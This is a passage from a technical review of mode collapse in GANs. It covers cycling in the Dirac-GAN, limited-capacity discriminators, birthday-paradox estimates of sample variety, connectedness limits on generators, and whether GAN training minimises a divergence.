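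The mode counts overstate how well unrolling works. The quarter-size model with ten unrolling steps reached 327 modes but put most of its probability on a few of them. Its reverse KL of 4.66 is what a generator spread evenly over only nine or ten modes would have. Doubling the size of the discriminator helped more than ten steps of unrolling.

On the ring, Metz and colleagues also tried updating the generator against the unrolled discriminator without the term for how the discriminator would respond to the update. The full method worked better, so a better-trained discriminator does not explain the whole improvement.

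### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a GAN so small that they could work out its cycling exactly. All the real data lie at the point 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator has one parameter, ψ, and gives a point x the raw score ψx, where a high score means "generated". They named this model the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point.

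With f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), the discriminator raises and the generator lowers

L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0)

This is the parallel-lines problem with each line shrunk to a point, so the JSD again gives the generator no direction. Training moves the generator anyway, because the discriminator is never at its best. For very small steps, the parameters change at the rates

dθ/dt = −ψ f′(ψθ)

dψ/dt = θ f′(ψθ)

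Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The discriminator's slope ψ grows and pushes the generator towards the data. When the generator reaches 0, the slope is at its steepest, so the generator overshoots. It turns back only after the slope has shrunk and changed sign. The rate of change of θ² + ψ² is 2θ(−ψf′) + 2ψ(θf′) = 0, so the two parameters circle the equilibrium at θ = ψ = 0 without getting closer to it.

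The eigenvalues show the same thing. At the equilibrium, the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the two rates, has rows (0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), 0). Its eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i, which is ±i/2 for this f. The real part of an eigenvalue determines whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. Here the real part is zero, so a small disturbance rotates without growing or shrinking.

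Real training takes steps of a finite size h. If both players move at once, the eigenvalues of one update are 1 ± h f′(0)i, and their absolute value is

√(1 + h² f′(0)²)

This is greater than 1 for every h, so the parameters spiral outwards. Near the equilibrium, with h = 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 0.125% per step and doubles in roughly 555 steps. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but does not reverse it.

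If the players take turns, with n_g generator steps and n_d discriminator steps per round, the eigenvalues are

1 − α²/2 ± √((1 − α²/2)² − 1), with α = √(n_g n_d) · h f′(0)

For α up to 2, the eigenvalues have an absolute value of exactly 1, and Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles. Extra discriminator steps only change α, so they make the cycle faster without damping it. The non-saturating loss converges in the limit of small steps, but extremely slowly. Wasserstein GANs and Kodali and colleagues' DRAGAN also fail to converge on this problem with a fixed number of discriminator steps. Zero-centred gradient penalties, which push the discriminator's slope towards zero, stop the cycling.

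### When the right solution attracts training

The Dirac-GAN cycles because nothing pushes the discriminator's slope ψ to zero once the generator has reached the data. At θ = 0, dψ/dt is zero whatever ψ is. The same can happen when real images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, because the data do not constrain the discriminator's slope perpendicular to the manifold, and that slope can push a perfect generator off it. Arjovsky and Bottou also assume thin supports, but the problem in their argument is that a perfect discriminator has no slope at the samples.

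Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that a standard GAN that starts close enough to the right solution converges to it exponentially fast. Convex–concave theory does not apply here because, even with linear networks, the GAN objective can be concave in the generator's parameters as well as the discriminator's. The proof's main conditions are that the generator can match the data exactly, that the discriminator is flat on the data, and that the generated and real distributions have the same support near the solution. The Dirac-GAN violates the last condition. They also found that Wasserstein GANs can cycle indefinitely near the solution. Their theorem does not contradict the local-equilibrium hypothesis, because it covers only the neighbourhood of the right solution and allows bad equilibria elsewhere.

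Thin clusters lie between these two cases. The real parts of the eigenvalues are then negative but tiny. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, showed that simultaneous updates converge near an equilibrium only if, for every eigenvalue λ, the learning rate satisfies

h < (1/|Re λ|) · 2 / (1 + (Im λ / Re λ)²)

If an eigenvalue has an imaginary part of 1 and a real part of −0.01, the learning rate h must be below 0.02. If the real part is −0.001, the limit falls to 0.002. A GAN can thus have a stable solution that training at ordinary learning rates does not reach.

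"The Numerics of GANs" trains a GAN on eight Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.01, spaced around a circle. With plain gradient steps, the generator is still jumping between modes after 20,000 steps. With consensus optimization, which adds a penalty on the size of the combined gradient to both players' losses, the generator converges smoothly to all eight modes. Near the solution, most eigenvalues of the gradient field's Jacobian lie very close to the imaginary axis, and the penalty moves them away from it.

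This experiment is evidence that a bad local equilibrium did not cause the failure, at least on this problem. The penalty leaves the points where both gradients are zero essentially unchanged, and it generally makes training converge to nearby local Nash equilibria, whether good or bad. If there had been a collapsed equilibrium nearby, consensus optimization should have tended to converge to it.

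Cycling can therefore occur without a bad equilibrium or a bad divergence. The Dirac-GAN's only equilibrium is the correct solution, but its data is a single point, so it cannot show mode collapse. Only experiments with several modes connect cycling with mode collapse, and the clearest of them use small networks on synthetic data. Cycling also explains collapse much better when the missing modes change during training than when they stay the same, so a permanent collapse needs another explanation.

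### Passing through collapse

Cycling can also end in a permanent collapse, as the toy model with a kinked discriminator in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* shows. Its generator multiplies the noise by a, where a = 1 is the right value and a = 0 is complete collapse, and its discriminator is b|x|. The constant c sets the strength of a penalty on b. While a is positive, training follows

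da/dt = −b/2

db/dt = (a − 1)/2 − cb

Combining the two equations shows that a − 1 behaves like a weight on a damped spring, with c as the friction. If a starts at a₀ > 1 and b at 0, the generator swings past the right answer and reaches a = 0 whenever c < 1 and

a₀ > 1 + e^(cπ/√(1 − c²))

Without friction, the generator collapses from any start above 2. From a₀ = 2.5, it collapses if c is below about 0.13 and converges to a = 1 if c is larger.

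The discriminator pushes the samples towards 0 from both sides, so they meet at the kink, and it holds them there as long as b is positive. The narrow generator then makes b fall until it is negative. Any small change in a would now lower the generator's loss by spreading the samples out again, so the collapsed state is not a local equilibrium. But the samples are identical, and a symmetrical push cannot separate them. Training reached this state by overshooting and stays there only as long as nothing disturbs it.

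The other toy model has a smooth discriminator, bx²/2, and collapses because of the learning rate. With infinitely small steps and no penalty, training keeps the quantity

H = b²/2 + (a² − 1)/4 − (log a)/2

constant. H is infinite at a = 0, so the generator never collapses completely, though it comes close. From a = 2.5 and b = 0, each orbit takes a down to about 0.11, where the samples have a ninth of the right spread. With a finite learning rate γ, every step adds a small error that increases H. The orbits widen, and the smallest value of a shrinks exponentially until the computer rounds it to zero.

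The proof requires c to be at most 1/17 and at most γ/144, which is about 0.0007 for γ = 0.1, so even a weak penalty puts the model outside the theorem. Both models have a single cluster, so they explain low variety within a mode but not mode dropping. If the discriminator is always optimal, both generators converge to the correct solution from any start except a = 0. The collapse in these models therefore comes entirely from the dynamics, whereas Sun and colleagues' local minima exist even against an optimal discriminator.

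### Discriminators of limited size

The weak-discriminator explanation does not depend on training dynamics. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) found that a generator needs only a finite number of distinct images for a discriminator with p parameters to be unable to distinguish its output from real data, however varied the real data are.

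Take m random samples from p_data and let the generator output only these m points, each equally often. A discriminator can expose this generator only if its average score over the m points differs from its average over all the data. For one fixed discriminator, the averages get closer as m grows, as in any opinion poll. The generator also has to pass against every other discriminator of the same size. Discriminators with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of them. The number of grid points is exponential in p, but the chance that one discriminator's averages differ by more than ε is exponentially small in mε². A sample size proportional to p is therefore enough to cover the whole grid. The exact condition is

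m ≥ c · p Δ² log(L L_φ p/ε) / ε²

The function φ replaces the logarithm in the loss, Δ bounds its size, L and L_φ bound how fast the discriminator and φ can change, and c is a universal constant. With high probability, no discriminator with p parameters then gains more than ε over guessing. Training the discriminator on more real images does not help, because its capacity limits this gain.

An unrestricted discriminator would detect the trick. Arora and colleagues compared a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution with a finite sample from it. The JSD was log 2, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance was at least 1.1. A GAN instead minimises what they call a neural net distance, the largest difference that a discriminator of the given size can find.

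Such a generator is also at an approximate equilibrium. If the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, no change to the generator alters its loss, and no change to the discriminator gains more than ε. This holds for large changes as well as small ones, so the equilibrium is global. In the case of two distant clusters, the collapsed generator's loss was clearly worse than the best possible one. Here the loss is within ε of its value when the generator matches the data, even though the generator lacks the data's variety.

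Arora and colleagues also showed that neural networks can produce such an equilibrium. A mixture of roughly p log p / ε² generators, each producing practically a single image, is enough against every discriminator of size p, and one generator with roughly p² parameters can imitate the whole mixture. They stress that gradient training will not necessarily find an equilibrium that exists.

The theorem shows that the loss does not enforce full variety, but it does not explain why a generator would drop four of the eight modes in a ring. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, before multiplying by the constant and the logarithm. A generator that produces 100 million different faces has little variety compared with all possible faces, but its samples would not look collapsed. The m images are also a random sample of the data, so they include every common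 mode in about the right proportion.

### Counting images with the birthday paradox

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether trained GANs have as little variety as the theorem allows. Their test relies on the birthday paradox: about √N draws from N equally likely items probably contain a repeat. For example, among 23 people, the chance that two share one of 365 birthdays is above 50%. Arora and Zhang drew a batch of s generated images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those by eye for near-duplicates. If about half of the batches contain one, the generator makes roughly s² different images. If the images are equally likely, a more careful estimate is s²/(2 log 2), or about 0.72s².

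For faces, they trained on CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 images from a DCGAN contained a duplicate at least half of the time. That implies at most about 160,000 different faces by their rule, or 115,000 by the more careful one, both fewer than the training set contains. Batches of 640 contained a duplicate 90% of the time, which gives a similar estimate of about 89,000. The duplicates differed from the nearest training images, so the generator had not just memorised the data. ALI, a GAN that also trains an encoder from images back to noise, needed batches of 1,000 for a 50% chance of a duplicate, which implies up to a million faces.

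On CIFAR-10, they tested a Stacked GAN, which generates each class of image separately:

| Class | Batch size at which a duplicate is more likely than not |
|---|---|
| Cars, frogs | 50 |
| Cats, trucks | 100 |
| Horses | 200 |
| Dogs | 300 |
| Aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 |

A batch size of 50 suggests that the generator can produce at most about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 car photographs in CIFAR-10. This generator had the best Inception Score on CIFAR-10 at the time, so a high score did not guarantee variety.

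A known weakness of the test is that its estimate is far too low if a generator makes one image 10% of the time and millions of others rarely, because duplicates then appear in very small batches. This happened with bedroom photographs, where the same noise pattern corrupted 43 of 900 DCGAN samples. But such an uneven distribution is itself a failure of variety. The estimate can also be too high, because the program that picks the pairs may miss duplicates, so Arora and Zhang treat their figures as upper bounds.

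To test the link with capacity, they trained DCGANs on faces with eight discriminators of different widths and kept everything else the same. The estimated number of different faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator and then levelled off. This pattern matches what the theorem suggests and agrees with the larger mode counts that Metz and colleagues got from larger discriminators. But a larger discriminator also gives the generator better gradients throughout training, so the trend fits several explanations.

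Arora and colleagues' own remedy, MIX+GAN, provides a less favourable test. It trains a small mixture of generators and discriminators. With five of each, it raised a DCGAN's Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single DCGAN with five times as many parameters reached only 7.34. On faces, a mixture of three still produced duplicates in batches of about 400, as an ordinary DCGAN did.

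The weak-discriminator account allows training to converge but does not require it. It does require a flawed measure of difference. In Arora and colleagues' account, the discriminator is too weak to detect what is missing from the generated images, whereas Arjovsky and Bottou described the opposite flaw, a perfect discriminator that separates real and generated images so easily that the generator learns nothing.

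### Generators that cannot tear their noise apart

The remaining explanation involves only the generator. Its noise usually comes from a Gaussian, which covers the whole noise space without gaps. A neural network is continuous, so nearby noise vectors give nearby outputs, and the set of all outputs forms one connected piece. The generator therefore cannot exactly match data that lie in separate clusters. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth et al., 2020) explains that it can either ignore some of the clusters or cover them and also produce samples in the gaps between them.

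The size of this effect depends on the generator's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two noise vectors. Suppose the noise is a single Gaussian number and the data form two equal clusters a distance d apart. To cross the gap, the generator needs an interval of noise at least d/L long. To divide its samples equally, it has to place that interval in the middle, where the Gaussian is densest. Neighbouring clusters on the ring of eight Gaussians are 0.765 apart, so with L = 10 about 3% of the samples fall in the gap between two such clusters. If d = L, the figure is 38%.

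More dimensions of noise barely help. A mathematical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, states that a flat cut has the smallest boundary of all the ways to divide Gaussian noise into two parts of given probability. Tanielian and colleagues used it to prove that a generator covering both clusters equally must have a precision α that satisfies

α + (d / (√(2π) L)) · exp(−Φ⁻¹(α/2)² / 2) ≤ 1

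where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For d = L, this limits precision to about 0.64, and the flat cut achieves 0.62.

The limit gets tighter with more modes, because each mode needs its own boundary in the noise. If M equally likely modes divide the noise space equally and the generator covers them all, the maximum precision for large M is about

exp(−ε²/2 − ε√(2 log M)), with ε = d/2L

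For ε = 0.1 and the 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST, the limit is about 0.69. It falls towards zero very slowly as M grows.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how steep a generator has to be for an exact fit. Two equal Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ overlap slightly, so a match is possible in principle, but only if

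L ≥ σ · exp(d² / 8σ²)

The generator needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 90σ at a distance of 6σ, and at least about 268,000σ at 10σ. An approximate fit is much easier. For two separate clusters that each hold half the data, the same paper shows that the total variation distance between the generated and real distributions, the largest difference in their probabilities for any event, is at least Φ(d/2L) − ½. This lower bound is only 1.5% for neighbouring clusters on the ring when L = 10.

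### Filling the gap or dropping a mode

Under this argument, the generator can either drop modes or place samples in the gaps between modes. With an optimal discriminator and the minimax loss, the better option is the one with the lower JSD. The JSD is symmetric, so a generator that places a share s of its samples in the gaps and distributes the rest like the data has the same JSD as one that drops a share s of the data and reproduces the remainder perfectly. With two equal clusters, covering both is therefore better than dropping one until half of the samples fall in the gap, which for a flat cut happens at d ≈ 1.35L. For any reasonably steep generator, stray samples give a lower JSD than a missing mode.

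The non-saturating loss has the opposite effect. Against an optimal discriminator, it minimises the softened reverse KL, which becomes infinite if the generator puts any probability where the data have none, so a connected generator does best by dropping a mode. Shannon and colleagues left open what would stop a generator from covering every mode when doing so lowers its loss. One answer is a limit on the generator's steepness, because covering every mode then raises the loss.

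The experiments show stray samples more often than missing modes. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) trained a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on separate line segments. The generator learned a connected shape that covered the segments and the space between them. The paper proposes making the noise disconnected or the generator discontinuous, for example by training several generators and picking one at random for each sample.

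Tanielian and colleagues assume that modern GANs cover most modes and that the remaining problem is stray samples between them. When they trained a GAN on two separate clusters, it split the noise plane along a line, and noise close to that line produced samples between the clusters. Their method leaves the generator unchanged and discards samples from regions of the noise space where its output changes fastest. This improved the fit of several generators, including BigGAN, a large image model. In the ring experiment by Lin, Khetan and colleagues, however, the ordinary GAN missed modes even though almost all of its samples lay close to a mode's centre. A generator that crosses most of the gaps between modes with so few stray samples is already very steep, so limited steepness alone is a doubtful explanation for the modes it missed.

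The connectedness argument does not depend on training reaching an equilibrium, and it holds for any divergence, because it concerns which distributions the generator can produce. This limit on the generator leads to mode dropping only if the loss is asymmetric.

It also shows a drawback of making networks smoother. Large image GANs such as BigGAN and StyleGAN2 limit how fast the generator's output can change, to stabilise training. Salmona and colleagues conclude that push-forward models, which turn Gaussian noise into data with a single network, face a provable trade-off between stable training and fitting separate modes. In their experiments, diffusion models fitted data with separate modes while the network they train stayed fairly smooth. Diffusion models generate data in many small steps, which can add up to a steep map even if no single step is steep.

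*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) applies the same limit to robots that learn from demonstrations, where one situation can allow several different correct actions. It treats the whole sampling process of a diffusion or flow model as one map from noise to actions. If that map is too smooth, it cannot give substantial probability to many separate actions. To do so, the map must either change sharply between nearby noise values or produce some actions that lie between the valid ones. In-between samples blur an image, but they can make a robot collide with an obstacle that it could have passed on either side.

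## Does GAN training minimise a divergence?

The divergence explanations of mode collapse, and Sun and colleagues' analysis of collapsed minima, assume that the discriminator is always optimal against the current generator, which game theory calls playing a best response. If the discriminator did this and could be any function, the generator would be descending the JSD or a related divergence. Kodali and colleagues' main objection is that training never satisfies this assumption. Real discriminators take only one or a few gradient steps before the generator changes. Kodali and colleagues point out that this can lead to completely different dynamics from best-response play, and they conclude that a theory based on best responses cannot explain why GANs are unstable.

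This objection does not depend on their hypothesis about local equilibria and is easier to test. If training descends a divergence, a GAN should fail on any problem where that divergence is flat.

### Finding a line in a high-dimensional space

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, built such a problem from the parallel-lines example. Each real data point is

x = z·W + b

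where z is one Gaussian random number, and W and b are random vectors with d components that stay fixed throughout the experiment. The data therefore lie on a line in a d-dimensional space, with d much larger than 1. The generator has the same form with its own W and b, so it can match the data exactly. The discriminator is a network with one hidden layer. Unless the two lines coincide, they share at most a single point, so the JSD is log 2 and gives the generator no direction.

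In a second experiment, the generator was overcomplete, taking up to d random numbers as input instead of the one it needed. Its samples could spread over a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, so it had to learn to squash them onto the line.

Every GAN trained for 200,000 generator steps with five discriminator updates per step, and the ordinary GAN used the non-saturating loss. Fedus and colleagues measured the error as the squared Fréchet distance, averaged over 1,000 runs per setting. The FID uses the same distance, but they computed it directly on the points' coordinates. Because the real and generated points are both Gaussian, this distance accounts for every difference between their distributions.

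The ordinary non-saturating GAN learned the line. In two dimensions, it also succeeded when the generator started on a line parallel to the data, where the JSD gives no gradient. Fedus and colleagues correctly argue that one success is enough to refute the claim that a GAN cannot solve this problem, but that claim is narrow. The result does not contradict Arjovsky and colleagues, who had shown that gradient descent on the JSD would fail. It shows that GAN training does something other than gradient descent on the JSD. The experiment also did not test the minimax loss, which is the loss the JSD describes.

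The ordinary GAN was not robust either. It could fit worse in higher dimensions, and it was the most sensitive of the variants to learning rates and other settings. It collapsed in one run with three-dimensional noise and a poor initialisation. A hundred discriminator updates per generator step gave a worse fit than one, five or ten. A gradient penalty on the discriminator helped with all of these problems.

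The decline with dimension may be geometric, since two random lines almost always cross in a plane but almost never do in three or more dimensions. But Fedus and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed as they added dimensions, so a badly tuned learning rate could also explain the decline.

The data in these experiments have only one cluster, so a run can fail by missing the line or by producing too narrow a spread along it, but it cannot drop a mode. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that disjoint supports leave the generator without a useful gradient, but they provide little evidence about why a generator would ignore one cluster and keep another.

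### How −log D keeps its gradient

Fedus and colleagues also explained how the non-saturating loss can work when the discriminator is nearly flat. Arjovsky and colleagues had illustrated the vanishing gradient with two widely separated Gaussians and an optimal discriminator. Fedus and colleagues redrew this illustration and showed that it is correct only for the minimax loss.

Let the data be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the generator produce the same Gaussian with mean 10. The raw score of the optimal discriminator is the logarithm of p_data/p_gen, which works out as

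s(x) = 50 − 10x

At a typical generated sample, x = 10, the score is −50, so D = σ(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The slope of D there is about −2 × 10⁻²¹, so its graph looks flat. The raw score, however, has a slope of −10 everywhere.

| Quantity at x = 10 | Slope |
|---|---|
| Discriminator output, D | −2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Minimax loss, log(1 − D) | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Non-saturating loss, −log D | 10 |

The slope of −log D is the slope of D divided by −D. Both are tiny, but their ratio is not, so the loss recovers the slope of the raw score. Gradient descent then moves the sample towards smaller x, where the data are. The minimax loss instead divides the slope of D by 1 − D, which is almost exactly 1, so its slope stays tiny.

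This fix works only if the raw score has a slope. If the discriminator gives exactly the same score to every point near a sample, as Arjovsky and Bottou's perfect discriminator does, both losses have zero gradient there.

Fedus and colleagues took the strong gradient as evidence against viewing GAN training as divergence minimisation. Shannon and colleagues replied that it shows only that the divergence is not the JSD. With an optimal discriminator, the non-saturating loss follows the gradient of the softened reverse KL. In this example, if the generator's mean is μ, that divergence is about μ²/2 − 2 log 2, and its slope is μ. At μ = 10 the divergence is about 48.6 and the slope is 10, the same as in the table. The two Gaussians are therefore not a counterexample to divergence minimisation.

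The result for the parallel lines is much harder to reconcile with the view that each step lowers a divergence. Shannon and colleagues assume that both distributions have positive density everywhere, and they acknowledge that GANs often violate this because the generator's noise has too few dimensions. They recommend adding noise throughout the generator, including at its output. Without such noise, the softened reverse KL between two separate lines is infinite at every distance, so, like the JSD, it doesn't indicate which way the generator should move, yet the generator still reached the data.

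### Would another divergence prevent collapse?

If the divergence caused mode collapse, a GAN built on a different one should collapse less. Kodali and colleagues trained GANs with the losses for five f-divergences: the forward KL, the reverse KL, the Pearson χ², the squared Hellinger distance and the total variation distance. An f-divergence is an average of some function of the ratio p_data/p_gen, and each function gives a different divergence and a matching pair of GAN losses. Every run used the same pair of networks, drawn from a set of architectures they had chosen to be hard to train, and they judged the runs by how the Inception Score changed over time.

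The ordinary GAN failed with all five. With their gradient penalty, DRAGAN, training was stable with every divergence except the total variation distance.

The result is evidence against the reverse-KL argument, because the GAN also failed with the forward KL, which penalises missing modes heavily. It is consistent with Arjovsky and Bottou's perfect-discriminator argument, from which they would also have expected all five failures. When the supports are disjoint, the forward KL, the reverse KL and the Pearson χ² are infinite and the other two divergences are at their maximum, so none of the five gives the generator a direction in which to improve. The experiment also used only one architecture, which was hard to train, and the Inception Score cannot show whether a failed run dropped modes or never learned to make images.

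Goodfellow had reached the same conclusion from GANs trained with the forward KL, which still produced few modes. But a GAN trained with a forward-KL loss does not necessarily minimise the forward KL. For a generated sample, the loss is −p_data/p_gen, apart from a constant. This is nearly flat where the sample is implausible, so f-GANs also have a non-saturating version, which uses −log(p_data/p_gen). The average of this expression over generated samples is, by definition, the reverse KL. As Shannon and colleagues point out, non-saturating forward-KL training therefore minimises the reverse KL, which it was supposed to avoid. An experiment with the forward KL is a fair test only if the generator keeps the original loss.

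Shannon and colleagues also describe a cleaner way to run the comparison, which is to train the discriminator in the usual way and change only the generator's loss. This works because the optimal discriminator only has to estimate p_data/p_gen, so it is the same for every f-divergence. Xu and colleagues did something close to this in diffusion distillation and found that the choice of divergence had only a small influence on variety.

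Near-perfect discrimination does not distinguish good runs from bad ones either, because Arjovsky and Bottou found it even when the DCGAN's samples were remarkably good. It could still contribute to bad runs, but it cannot explain on its own why some runs go badly and others don't. The divergence account needs another factor that differs between runs, and the obvious candidate is how the discriminator learns.

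### What the divergence still describes

Kodali and colleagues concede that the divergence view can be useful for reasoning about the equilibrium that training eventually approaches. Shannon and colleagues make a stronger case for it. If the discriminator can be any function, training can stop only where the discriminator is optimal for the current generator and no small change to the generator's parameters changes the divergence to first order. The divergence therefore limits where training can stop, even if it does not describe the path training takes. This does not guarantee a good generator, because a collapsed generator also meets these conditions if it is at a local minimum of the divergence over the generator's parameters.

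They also proved that, for every f-divergence, the generator's gradient against an optimal discriminator equals the gradient of the divergence. Training the discriminator for very many steps before each generator step, but not so many that it overfits, is therefore practically the same as gradient descent on the divergence. If a strong discriminator gives the generator a weak gradient, the cause is the divergence.

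Shannon and colleagues' fit of a single Gaussian to a mixture of two also shows how much the outcome changes when the discriminator is good but not optimal. For four generator losses, each corresponding to a different divergence, they compared training with the exact optimal discriminator to training with a learned one. The learned discriminator was a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units, and it took five steps per generator step. With it, the generator's updates did not follow the divergence's gradient exactly, but after 4,000 generator steps every run had ended near the minimum of the divergence corresponding to its loss.

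This is direct evidence that five steps can be close enough to a best response. However, the discriminator's task is easy here, because the generator has only two parameters and the distributions overlap completely. The choice of divergence mattered because a single Gaussian cannot match the data. If the generator can match the data and nearly does, all f-divergences agree up to a constant factor, so the choice stops mattering.

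The hundred-update runs of Fedus and colleagues also support the divergence view. When the data and the generated samples lay on separate lines, the GAN did worse with more discriminator steps, which bring the discriminator closer to a perfect one. That fits the erratic gradients that Arjovsky and Bottou measured against a frozen generator. Kodali and colleagues are therefore right about training with one or a few steps, and the optimal-discriminator analysis becomes more accurate as the number of steps grows. No one has established how many steps it takes before that analysis becomes the better description, and the number probably depends on the networks and the data.

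### Theory that follows the discriminator as it learns

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, derives the optimal discriminator for the ideal game but notes that practitioners train with finite samples, finite networks and alternating gradient steps. A stronger discriminator detects more differences between real and generated data, but is harder to optimise and needs more data.

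Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* that alternating training does not necessarily follow the gradient of a divergence. A divergence is the value of the training objective after the discriminator has fully responded to the generator, so its gradient includes the effect of the discriminator's response to changes in the generator. Alternating training computes the generator's gradient with the discriminator held fixed, so this gradient can be nonzero even where the divergence is constant.

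In the least-squares GAN, the discriminator learns to output 1 on real samples and −1 on generated ones, and the generator minimises the average of f² over generated samples, where f is the discriminator's output. If no generated sample coincides with a real one, an optimal discriminator reaches these values exactly, so the generator's loss is (−1)² = 1 wherever the generated samples are. But the gradient of f² at a generated sample is 2f times the slope of f, which is −2 times the slope. If f increases towards the data, gradient descent therefore moves the sample towards the data.

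Whether the discriminator slopes that way depends on the network. The loss uses only the discriminator's values at the training samples, so an unrestricted discriminator has infinitely many optimal versions, which can have any slope. Franceschi and colleagues therefore modelled the discriminator as a network trained by gradient steps.

They used the neural tangent kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how much a gradient step on an example x changes the network's output at another point y. In an extremely wide network, this kernel hardly changes during training. The discriminator's output is then its starting value plus a weighted sum of the functions k(x, ·), one for each real or generated sample x. This determines its value everywhere, including between the samples. They proved that this discriminator is unique and, for the usual architectures, has a well-defined slope at almost every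 point.

They worked out what the generator minimises when the loss is the difference between the discriminator's average outputs on real and generated samples. If the discriminator starts from zero before each generator step and trains for a time t, its output is t times the difference between the kernel k averaged over real samples and over generated ones. The generator then descends the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with kernel k. Its gradient grows in proportion to t but keeps the same direction. Too many discriminator steps can therefore make the generator's updates too large rather than too small. This is a plausible explanation for the failures at a hundred discriminator updates, although Fedus and colleagues used a different loss.

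GAN training can minimise a measure of difference at every step, but this measure depends on the discriminator's architecture and is neither the JSD nor the Wasserstein distance. Franceschi and colleagues did not determine what the measure is for the least-squares loss and most other losses.

Minimising an MMD does not rule out mode collapse, as the trapped samples in Becker and colleagues' model show. The kernel of a real network may behave better than the Gaussian kernel they chose. Franceschi and colleagues moved free samples towards eight Gaussians in a ring. With the difference loss and an infinitely wide network, the samples matched the target perfectly, and ReLU networks did better than a standard RBF kernel.

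Restarting the discriminator before every generator step is a large simplification. In practice the discriminator keeps what it learned from earlier generators, and this memory causes the Dirac-GAN to cycle. If its discriminator restarted from zero each time, its slope would always push the generator towards the data, and the cycling would disappear. So the model captures the discriminator's architecture but leaves out cycling, one of the main rival causes of collapse. *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (2026) applies the same constant-kernel approximation to physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy differential equations, and derives how the discriminator learns while the generator stays fixed.

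Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, analyse training in which the generator and discriminator each take one gradient step per sample. The real data consist of a few hidden features, each a direction in n-dimensional space, plus noise. The generator is linear and must learn those directions. The discriminator scores a point by the squared length of its projection onto the discriminator's own set of directions. As n grows, the random paths of the individual weights average out, and the overlaps between the true, generated and discriminator directions follow an exact set of differential equations.

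These equations show when the generator learns. Let λ be the strength of a feature (the average square of its coordinate), η the noise variance, and τ_D and τ_G the learning rates of the discriminator and generator. If the generator gives each feature the right strength and both players face the same noise, then a feature can be learned, and the correct solution is stable, when

τ_D η² < λ < 2 τ_D² η² / τ_G

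With η = 1, τ_D = 0.1 and τ_G = 0.01, this range runs from 0.1 to 2. The generator does not learn the feature below this range, and the correct solution is unstable above it, so training that starts nearby moves away. Doubling the generator's learning rate lowers the upper limit to 1.

In this model, whether a GAN keeps a correct solution depends partly on the learning rates. No divergence between p_data and p_gen involves learning rates, so the divergence alone cannot determine the outcome, even though both players follow gradients of a single loss. If the generator assigns too little strength to a feature, the correct solution can also become unstable, and new equilibria can appear in which the discriminator stays aligned with a generated direction and the generator is only partly right. Bond and Doğan did not determine whether those equilibria are stable.

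The model cannot show mode dropping, because its discriminator depends only on second moments, the averages of products of pairs of coordinates. It cannot distinguish four clusters from one with the same second moments, so it cannot penalise a generator for leaving out the other three. Bond and Doğan trained on mixtures of two and four classes and on a single Gaussian, all with the same second moments. The average overlap between the true and generated directions, which runs from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.0039 between the three.

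## Is a collapsed GAN at an equilibrium?

Bond and Doğan's equations determine when training that starts near the correct solution stays there. Kodali and colleagues' hypothesis raises the question of whether training also stays near a collapsed solution. If collapsed networks are at a stable equilibrium, the discriminator should have fully adjusted to the collapsed generator, and training should return to that equilibrium after a small disturbance.

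### A run that stayed collapsed for a while

Sun and colleagues looked for the collapsed state their theorem describes in a small training run. The data were 100 points on a line, about half near 0 and half near 4. Both networks had four layers, with ten units per hidden layer in the discriminator and five in the generator. Each network took ten steps per iteration, and the generator used the non-saturating loss.

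When a generator has collapsed onto one of two equal clusters, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/3 on that cluster and 1 on the other, and its loss is 0.48. During training, the discriminator's loss fell to about 0.48. At iteration 2,800 the generated samples were near 0, and the discriminator output about 1/3 there and about 1 at 4. The networks had approached this state several times before, for example between iterations 2,000 and 2,500. Eventually the generator escaped and covered both clusters.

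The match is good evidence that the discriminator had fully adjusted to a collapsed generator. But it does not show that the pair was at a local equilibrium, which also depends on the discriminator's scores between the clusters. Its outputs at 0 and 4 do not determine those scores.

If the run used the same noise vectors throughout, training was deterministic, and the networks could not have escaped from a stable stationary point. If it used new noise vectors at each step, random fluctuations could have carried the networks out of a shallow basin. Sun and colleagues cite a result that gradient descent with added random noise eventually leaves such a basin, after a time that grows exponentially with the basin's depth.

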